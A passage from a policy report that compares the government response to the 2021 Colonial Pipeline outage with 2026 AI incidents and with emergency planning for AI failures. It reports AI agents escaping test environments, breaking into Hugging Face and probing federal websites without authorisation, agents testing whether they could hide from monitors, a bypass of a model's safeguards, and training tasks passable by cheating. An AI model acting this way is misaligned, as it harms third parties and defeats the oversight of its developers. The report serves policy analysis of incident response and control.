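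Visible action may also have calmed buyers. The Department of Energy advises states to share timely information to prevent panic, which shows that officials believe in this effect but is not evidence for it. Kevin Book, an energy analyst, gave Bloomberg a more political explanation for the waivers: "It is hard for elected officials to do nothing when pump prices are rising."

The timing gives little reason to think the waivers calmed drivers. The 14 percent jump in demand came on the day that EPA issued its first two waivers and cabinet secretaries asked the public not to hoard. Wood Mackenzie judged that such pleas had little effect. Panic buying was still widespread two days after the pipeline restarted, according to Reuters' *U.S. capital running out of gas, even as Colonial Pipeline recovers* (2021), although news of the restart should have been more reassuring than any waiver. Buying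 might have been worse without the announcements, but there is no evidence of this in the data.

### What the official reviews covered

The Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident*, its public page on the outage, lists the agencies' actions, including the two EPA waivers of 11 May and the two Jones Act waivers. It describes the aim as getting fuel to affected areas but does not assess the results.

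State energy officials used the outage mainly to plan for the next one. Bolton's slides list limits on truck weights and drivers' hours among the policies states have to consider. In the same presentation, Megan Levy of Wisconsin's energy office said her state's plan for fuel shortages includes waivers for gasoline standards and trucks, and measures such as minimum purchases. Neither official estimated how much fuel the 2021 waivers had delivered.

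The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concentrated on preventing another attack. It first responded with *Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack Highlights Need for Better Federal and Private-Sector Preparedness*, published on 18 May 2021, and testified to the Senate about pipeline security that July.

GAO found in a 2022 report that the federal fuel reserves in the Northeast held less than two days' worth of the region's consumption and that bureaucracy and poor locations made them slow to use. Frank Rusco, a GAO director, told Connecticut Public (2022) that a crisis calls for "something that you can do immediately." In May 2021, the relief for truck drivers came closest to this because drivers could use it on the day FMCSA issued it.

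## AI incidents of 2026 in which developers decided when to stop and restart

In 2026 two leading American AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped parts of their work after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. Each company chose what to stop, set its own conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them, much as Colonial did with its pipeline. Governments had little part in these decisions. The European Commission has had the power to restrict AI models on the market since 2 August 2026, but no US agency has clear power to stop a company from training one.

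### The attack on Hugging Face and the decisions before it

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to do long tasks with little human direction. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of them escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

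The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. According to OpenAI's August technical report, one of its teams noticed around 26 May that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about one of the cyberattack tests, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of a software service inside its research network. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

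Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signs as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. Its staff faced a harder judgement than Colonial's control-room supervisor, who had a ransom note in front of him, because an alert from a test meant to provoke attacks can look much like the test working properly.

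Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it connected them to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containing them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Stopping the research model took far longer than the 15 minutes Colonial's staff needed to stop the pipeline. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, shut down the known work using that family of models by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. On 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too. A company can run copies of a model in many places at once, so staff must find them all before a decision to stop takes full effect.

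### OpenAI's first pause

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Astra had played no part in the attack, so OpenAI was acting partly on a danger it expected.

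Before starting the large run, OpenAI wanted smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards and provide more evidence that its models behaved as intended. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

OpenAI wrote these requirements and decided when it had met them. Neither announcement gives a measurable threshold for the restart or names an outside body that approved it. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation, and METR published its findings two days before the restart. But METR examined the agents' behavior, and OpenAI does not say that either group reviewed the decision to resume.

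The company said the security work had been expensive and had delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. The company also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This resembles Colonial's stop work authority, and it reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when staff let a suspicious test continue.

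OpenAI's most concrete evidence of better behaviour came from a simulation based on the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had played a smaller part in the attack, went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the simulation itself and published the result to support Astra's release. The large training run was also for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

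### The September pause

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced another pause in training on 25 September, hours after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The immediate cause was a separate incident that month, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

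OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Colonial had announced its pipeline restart the day it happened. An OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* put the pause at 11 days, so it must have begun around 20 September, five days before the public heard about it. Anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have believed that training was still paused for three weeks after it restarted.

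Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown weaknesses, which the company then fixed, and it also tightened its network. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. A test like this is better grounds for a restart than a general statement of confidence, because the safeguards can fail it.

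Outsiders still could not confirm that the repairs worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

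### Anthropic's pauses

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused outside cyberattack tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It restarted its own tests after adding software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. For outside tests, it asked the testers to commit to practices including checking that the environment is sealed before each test and monitoring the model throughout.

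Anthropic also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in the training environments it considered riskier. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending an improved version of the monitoring software.

The company had made a similar decision before any of these incidents became public. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent for problems such as tasks a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automatic warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use too long.

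| What stopped | Stated condition for restarting | Restarted | Restart made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | New safety and security requirements | 28 August | 1 September |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October | 23 October |
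| Outside cyberattack tests of Anthropic's models | New practices for testers | By 31 August | 31 August |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | New monitoring software or a manual review | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August |

Anthropic's conditions were more specific than OpenAI's first ones, since an outsider with access could check whether a tester had sealed an environment. But Anthropic too was judging its own work, and it admitted in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

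Anthropic does not think pauses by single companies are enough. It distinguishes a company putting safety ahead of its own speed from an industry agreeing to slow down together, which it says needs government involvement and a way to verify compliance. The argument is reasonable, though it suits a company that would like its rivals to slow down too. A developer that pauses alone loses time to competitors, which gives it a reason to set conditions for restarting that it can meet quickly.

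### When governments found out

Law enforcement first heard about the July attack from the victim, Hugging Face. The company said on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion, five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names the companies affected, outside lawyers, a security firm and the independent researchers, but no government agency, though it may have contacted officials privately. Colonial, which knew at once that it was the victim of a crime, called the FBI on the morning of the attack.

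The incidents on federal websites also took place in the summer, but the public did not learn of them until 25 September. OpenAI warned the agencies, though it is unclear when. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents collected public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. At the Department of Education, they found keys for retrieving government data but gathered only public information. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's also tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that its systems were affected.

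Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The New York Times reported this in October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the government had "immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected repair their systems. He did not say when officials had found out, or which law authorized the instruction.

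The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. Because the institute ran the test, it did not have to wait for a developer to report the incident. Officials can see failures first-hand this way, but only those that occur in their own tests.

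The delays also had consequences outside government. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. Organisations cannot look for damage or change their passwords until they know about such activity, so they may remain exposed while a developer spends weeks on its own review.

### The White House accord and the new task force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on advanced AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence." The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding."

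Trump had already ruled out a harder approach. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in September, he agreed to share information about AI dangers but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

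On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force coordinates the administration's AI policy and has 120 days to make recommendations. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

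At its first meeting, the force set up committees on incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). Clayton has said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat," and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. But the force was still considering whether to make companies report such incidents, and it can only recommend new rules. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer, also a Democratic representative, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections.

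### What the law lets governments do

| Law | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demand information, evaluate a model, and have its provider restrict, withdraw or recall it | Exempts research and development before a model goes on the market |
| US Defense Production Act | Put certain orders first and collect information from industry | Designed to increase production |
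| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Act against unfair or deceptive practices, sometimes by having a company delete a model | Cases are slow |
| California's SB 53 | Receive incident reports and seek fines | No power to stop training |

#### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission the most direct powers. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

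These enforcement powers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Even if they had started earlier, they would have been hard to apply, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model most responsible for the attack was never meant for release. The Commission would have had a stronger case for applying them to GPT-5.6 Sol, if that model was available in Europe.

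The September pause came after the powers took effect, but OpenAI described it as its own decision. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has attributed any of its pauses to an order from the Commission or any other authority.

#### US federal law

The Defense Production Act would suit these cases even less than it suited the Colonial outage, because a government worried about an AI model would usually want the company to stop work rather than fill an order. Officials might try to divert computing capacity from a training run under the act's power to allocate facilities, but that use would be new and the company could challenge it in court. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

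The Defense Production Act is better suited to getting information. In October 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order that required companies to report on their largest training runs, the security of their models and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. With a similar rule in 2026, officials might have learned about OpenAI's large run before it began, but the rule would not have let them forbid the run.

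The FTC can go further in particular cases. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app maker, to delete facial recognition models the company had developed with users' photos after misleading them about how it used the technology. The commission could in principle seek limits on a developer that had misled customers about safety or put them at unreasonable risk. But such cases usually take months or years, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days.

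Criminal law is not much quicker, and it generally covers people who break into computers deliberately. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

#### State law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The law does not let the state stop a training run or decide when one may restart.

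It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack had to be reported. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even if the attack qualified, the 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

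OpenAI has called for California to amend the law so that developers must monitor their most advanced models for serious incidents during training and testing. The amendment would cover the stage when the July attack occurred, but the developer would still do the monitoring.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due about a month later.

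## When managing consequences suits an AI emergency

The fuel waivers and longer driving hours of May 2021 dealt with the effects of a pipeline shutdown that had already happened. Such measures suit an AI emergency in which a service has gone down and its users need an alternative. They cannot replace stopping an AI system that is still doing damage, although they can repair some of the damage and make a shutdown easier to order.

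Few writers on AI emergencies look to the Colonial outage for lessons. Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions the attack on Colonial when warning that language models have probably increased the danger of disabling cyberattacks, but it compares attacks rather than government responses. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws instead on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses stock-market trading halts and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. The conditions below and the AI counterparts of the fuel measures are therefore inferences from the events of 2021.

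### Five conditions from the pipeline outage

The most important condition is that the dangerous activity has already stopped. Colonial had shut its pipeline, so nothing got worse at the source while officials looked for fuel. If the pipeline had been running and leaking, extra trucks would not have stopped the leak, and someone would have had to shut the pipeline.

The harm also has to come from a lost service, because no substitute can undo a theft or an injury. During the Colonial outage, drivers lacked gasoline, and gasoline from any other source would do.

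Waivers help only if substitutes exist and rules prevent their use, which was only partly true in 2021. Drivers and nearby fuel were scarcest, and waivers could add only a little of either.

Relief needs time to arrive. Full tanks gave officials a few days in 2021, and most of the measures still came late.

The operator should also want roughly what the public wants. Colonial largely did, because it earned its money by moving fuel.

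| Condition | Colonial, May 2021 | An AI service goes dark | An AI system keeps attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dangerous activity has stopped | Yes | Usually | No |
| The harm is lost service | Yes | Mostly | Only in part |
| Rules hold back substitutes | In part | In part | No substitute for a stop |
| The harm grows slowly | Over several days | Depends on users' backups | Often not |
| The operator wants what the public wants | Largely | Largely | Doubtful |

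Relief can still be possible in an emergency that meets only some of these conditions. If there are no rules to lift, officials can pay for substitutes or share them out, and if they distrust the operator, they can try to check its claims. But if the system is still causing harm, somebody has to stop it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 an AI service went offline after an order from the US government. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to keep them from foreign nationals, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, according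 to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the bypass technique in over 99 percent of cases, and government specialists tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds the length down, but users went without the model for 19 days, more than three times as long as Colonial's pipeline was down.

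Parts of the fuel response had counterparts in the AI emergency. On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations before other users. FERC had been ready to prioritise some of Colonial's customers similarly, but never did. Substitutes were easy to find because the order covered only Anthropic's two newest models. Opus 4.8, an older model, now answers when the new filter blocks a request to Fable 5.

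The suspension was a mild test, though, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have come to depend on it. Suspending a model that hospitals had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

The roles were also reversed from 2021, with Anthropic wanting to restart and the government deciding when it could. When an official order causes an outage, officials can probably help users more by changing the order than by offering relief downstream. A few days' notice, for example, might have let Anthropic verify some customers and keep serving them, but it would also have left the suspected weakness open for those days.

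### What hospitals would need in a longer outage

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and draft the notes. KFF Health News reports an estimate that a third of healthcare providers have access to one. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that gave scribes to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. According to *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* (Bruce, 2026), adoption at Stanford Health Care has reached 48 percent, while executives had expected 30 percent at this stage.

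A study of five academic medical centres linked scribes to 0.49 more visits a week for each clinician who used one, according to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026). If all 2,400 clinicians used scribes and lost that gain, their health system would handle fewer visits each week:

2,400 × 0.49 ≈ 1,180

At Stanford's rate of adoption, the loss would be about 560. Patients would wait longer, but few would be in danger at first, because doctors can still write their own notes.

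Other AI tools are harder to do without. Some radiology departments use AI to decide which scans a doctor should read first. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, says that clinical teams often have no practised manual backup for such tools. It cites a cyber outage that forced radiologists to transcribe reports by hand and delay non-urgent cases.

Censinet has a commercial interest in this worry, but others share it. Dr. Jayne, a physician who writes about health technology, expects clinicians who have never seen a traditional paper chart to soon outnumber those who have. A hospital can rely on staff who can work without the software much as a region relies on stored fuel during a pipeline outage, but it will have fewer such staff if nobody practises.

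#### Knowing who is affected

The equivalent of DOE's supply tracking would be a list showing which AI products each hospital relies on, which model each product runs on, and which hospitals have practised working without those products. The model matters because competing AI scribes may run on the same one and fail together. Weekly figures like EIA's would be too slow, so hospitals would have to report within hours.

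It is less clear who would keep this list. DOE handles fuel shortages, but the failure of a widely used AI model could disrupt hospitals, banks and pipelines at the same time. In *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?*, Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025) study Colonial alongside the cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims. They already list the lack of a lead agency among the weaknesses of US cyber defence.

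Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and set up ways to share threat information, partly because attackers could take AI services offline. It also warns of attacks in which a service appears to work while malicious code spreads. Such an attack would not meet the conditions for relief, because users would not know they had lost anything.

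#### Lifting the rules that block substitutes

Privacy rules and contracts limit where a hospital can send recordings of its patients, so it cannot switch to just any chatbot that still works. A temporary waiver could speed up approval of a second supplier. Regulators and insurers could also extend deadlines for records and claims, which would free doctors' time without moving any data.

EPA's 2021 fuel waivers risked somewhat worse air quality for a few weeks, whereas a leaked medical record can't be made private again. Waiving privacy rules is therefore riskier than waiving fuel rules, and hospitals would do better to approve a backup supplier before they need one.

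AI companies' own safeguards can also block a substitute. While Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, some commercial models were reportedly of limited use because their safeguards restricted analysis of real attack commands, according to EY, a consultancy. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model it could run on its own computers. A fuel-style waiver would not have helped, because the restrictions came from the companies rather than from a federal rule. Developers could agree in advance to relax such safeguards for investigators whose identity they have checked.

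#### Finding enough computing power

Switching suppliers works only if the others have enough computers. Suppose a provider with 45 percent of the market, about Colonial's share of East Coast fuel, goes down and all its customers move elsewhere. The remaining providers had been handling the other 55 percent, so their workload would rise by:

45 ÷ 55 ≈ 82 percent

The other large pipeline serving the Southeast was nearly full before Colonial stopped. In an AI outage, the remaining providers could also be near capacity, because few companies are likely to keep that much expensive equipment idle. Those providers could serve hospitals first, or offer a smaller model that needs less computing power.

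An AI service also has no equivalent of fuel already on its way to customers, so users lose it at once. They could get it back quickly, without waiting two weeks for a delivery from Houston. An outage of a few hours would end before any agency could issue a waiver, and only backups that hospitals had already arranged would help.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Colonial Pipeline Incident Shows the Need for Broader Thinking* criticises discussions of cyber resilience for focusing on how fast an organisation can restore its own service. In a short AI outage, customers' ability to manage without the service may matter more.

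### When the running system is the danger

Suppose instead that AI agents escape their developer's control and break into 50 organisations a day, while response teams can repair 20 a day. After ten days, the agents have broken into 500 organisations and the teams have repaired 200, leaving 300 waiting. With 50% more teams, 200 would still be waiting. If someone stops the agents after three days, the original teams can repair all 150 affected organisations by the end of the eighth day.

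More help downstream slows the backlog's growth, but the backlog keeps growing unless repairs outpace new break-ins. These numbers are invented, and they are too favourable to the response teams because they are based on the assumptions that every organisation can be repaired and that the agents do not get faster.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by working through possible emergencies. In one, a developer under competitive pressure uses its model to speed up its own AI research until nobody can control the result. They argued that within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government should halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. US agencies still have no clear power to order such a halt.

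Wasil and colleagues also consider an emergency in which a foreign government steals a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the developer can't stop the stolen copy by shutting down its own. They concentrate on preventing theft because nobody can "unrelease" the weights.

Governments also need to recognise when to act. The highest level of the severity scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes systems that no longer respond to corrective measures. But Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant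 resources before anyone detects the danger.

#### What relief can still do

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI less likely, defence keeps it from succeeding, and remedies limit the damage if it succeeds. The fuel waivers were remedies. In an AI attack, defence is also possible, because an organisation that fixes its software in time may escape a break-in even while the AI agents are running.

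In the example above, patching that protected half the targets would cut the break-ins to 25 a day. That is a large improvement, but the teams can repair only 20 a day.

AI can help with the patching. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses advanced models to strengthen the defences of organisations that build or maintain critical systems. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) wants the federal government to support such work so that infrastructure operators adopt AI defences faster than threats emerge.

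Officials can also warn likely targets. CISA would coordinate the civilian response to a major cyberattack, while DOE has a large role in defending infrastructure, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. A useful warning includes what an organisation should look for in its systems, and the developer's records of its agents' actions may be the best source of that information. For restoring services after an attack, Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

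#### How preparation makes a shutdown easier

Stopping a system that has spread could require cutting off data centres, networks or even electricity. Gruetzemacher suggests officials take such steps when the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the shutdown would cause. Under this rule, good backups let officials act sooner.

If shutting down a region's data centres would cost $10 billion, for example, officials would wait for an incident that caused about that much damage. If hospitals, banks and shops could work offline and the cost fell to $2 billion, officials could act when the damage reached about $2 billion.

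When a threat spreads quickly, waiting until it has caused $2 billion of damage might be too late, so the rule should instead have officials compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage they expect if they do nothing. Their estimate of that damage would be very uncertain, which is another reason to prepare in advance so that shutdowns cost less.

Gruetzemacher limits this benefit to cases where an AI system is working against human control and leaders must decide how far to escalate. For accidental failures, such as systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he prefers circuit breakers that trip automatically. Nobody has to authorise these breakers at the time, but backups would still reduce the harm they cause.

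He also warns against lifting containment before removing the threat, because the danger could return. Backups might therefore have to last for weeks, while users press for their services to resume. By then the emergency has become a loss of service, and measures suited to an outage become useful. The Fable 5 suspension was a small-scale example, in which the government's concern about a risky model left its users without a service.

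### The case for preparing relief

Governments already have some of the powers they need for relief. In 2021, FMCSA lifted the limits on drivers' hours two days after Colonial shut down, without waiting for Congress. Chatham House similarly argues that international bodies such as the Financial Stability Board could extend their existing crisis arrangements to AI without waiting for states to agree on a treaty.

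Powers designed for other emergencies can be a poor fit, however, as the permits for heavier fuel trucks were in 2021. A hospital waiver might depend on whether a software failure counted as a disaster, so before an outage, officials should check which rules they can lift.

Governments have begun some planning for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The US administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for planning to minimise the effects on critical services if AI systems fail. But The Future Society, which works on AI emergency preparedness, says no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

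Relief also works without control of the technology, which matters more as advanced AI gets cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. No government could closely supervise every developer in a field growing this fast, but a hospital with a tested backup is better protected whichever system fails.

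In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He argues that a country that handles them well could gain more from AI in the long run than one that develops it first, because losses from accidents reduce the overall benefit. He supports this with hypothetical scenarios rather than measurements. The argument is still useful for governments that want rapid adoption, since it gives them a reason to pay for backups that is unrelated to slowing AI down.

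There is little evidence that such preparation works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Governments could gather better evidence by recording results from the start, which FMCSA failed to do in 2021.

### The case against relying on it

Relief works best when people can repair the harm later, as when a late delivery refills an empty gas station. It cannot undo a death caused by the failure of a hospital's systems. Bernardi and colleagues support adaptation but accept that some AI risks could cause permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly.

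Gruetzemacher answers that preparation can also keep it possible to stop a system. He suggests robots that stop working unless people regularly reauthorise them, and physical switches that can cut the power whatever the software does. These ideas are sensible, but they are ways to stop a system, so they support the view that relief alone is not enough.

#### Whether relief weakens operators' incentives

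An operator that expects the government to soften the effects of a failure has less reason to prevent one. DOE kept its northeastern gasoline reserve small partly for this reason.

The 2021 relief probably had little effect on Colonial's incentives, because it replaced so little of the pipeline's flow. It also did not prevent stricter rules. According to an analysis published by The CyberWire, the disruption led the government to give the agencies that oversee pipelines, rail, aviation, water and healthcare clear instructions on security requirements.

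In an AI outage, relief could even strengthen a company's incentive to be reliable, because a hospital that moves to a rival under a waiver might stay there. Colonial's customers, by contrast, went back to it because no other pipeline could carry their fuel. The threat of losing customers is weaker if the rival AI company depends on the same underlying model, or if switching is expensive.

The objection is stronger when an AI system harms people who never chose to use it. If the government pays to repair hospital systems that a developer's AI agents broke into, the developer avoids part of the cost of its mistake. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) finds that companies already lack the commercial incentives to manage AI's national security risks.

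Governments could reduce this problem by repairing the damage first and charging the developer afterwards. The Heritage Foundation argued after the Colonial outage that the government should not respond by expanding its control. Governments that take this advice on AI will rely even more on making operators pay for the harm they cause.

#### Whether officials would know enough

In 2021, officials relied on Blount for the restart date, though drivers and retailers could report empty stations themselves. Users would also notice an AI outage themselves, as a hospital would if its AI scribe stopped working. A break-in is harder to see, and an organisation that misses one may have to wait for the developer to report it.

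CNAS expects voluntary information-sharing to fall short as AI companies come to have more to lose from openness. It recommends that the government prepare a plan to make sharing and testing mandatory if that happens. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment if necessary.

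Under that proposal, an incident is any event that weakens a claim in the developer's case that its system does not threaten national security, which could include a near miss. If OpenAI had claimed that its test environment was sealed, it would have had to report the agent that reached the internet in May 2026, about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Because a report still gives the developer's version of events, Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular interviews with AI companies' staff, a hotline for urgent concerns and government auditors inside the companies, modelled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor who already knew the systems could help officials judge whether a stop was complete and whether a restart was safe.

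The Fable 5 case shows that government specialists can test a developer's safeguards during a suspension. They had more than two weeks, and both models were already offline. During an attack they might have only hours, too little time to start arranging access.
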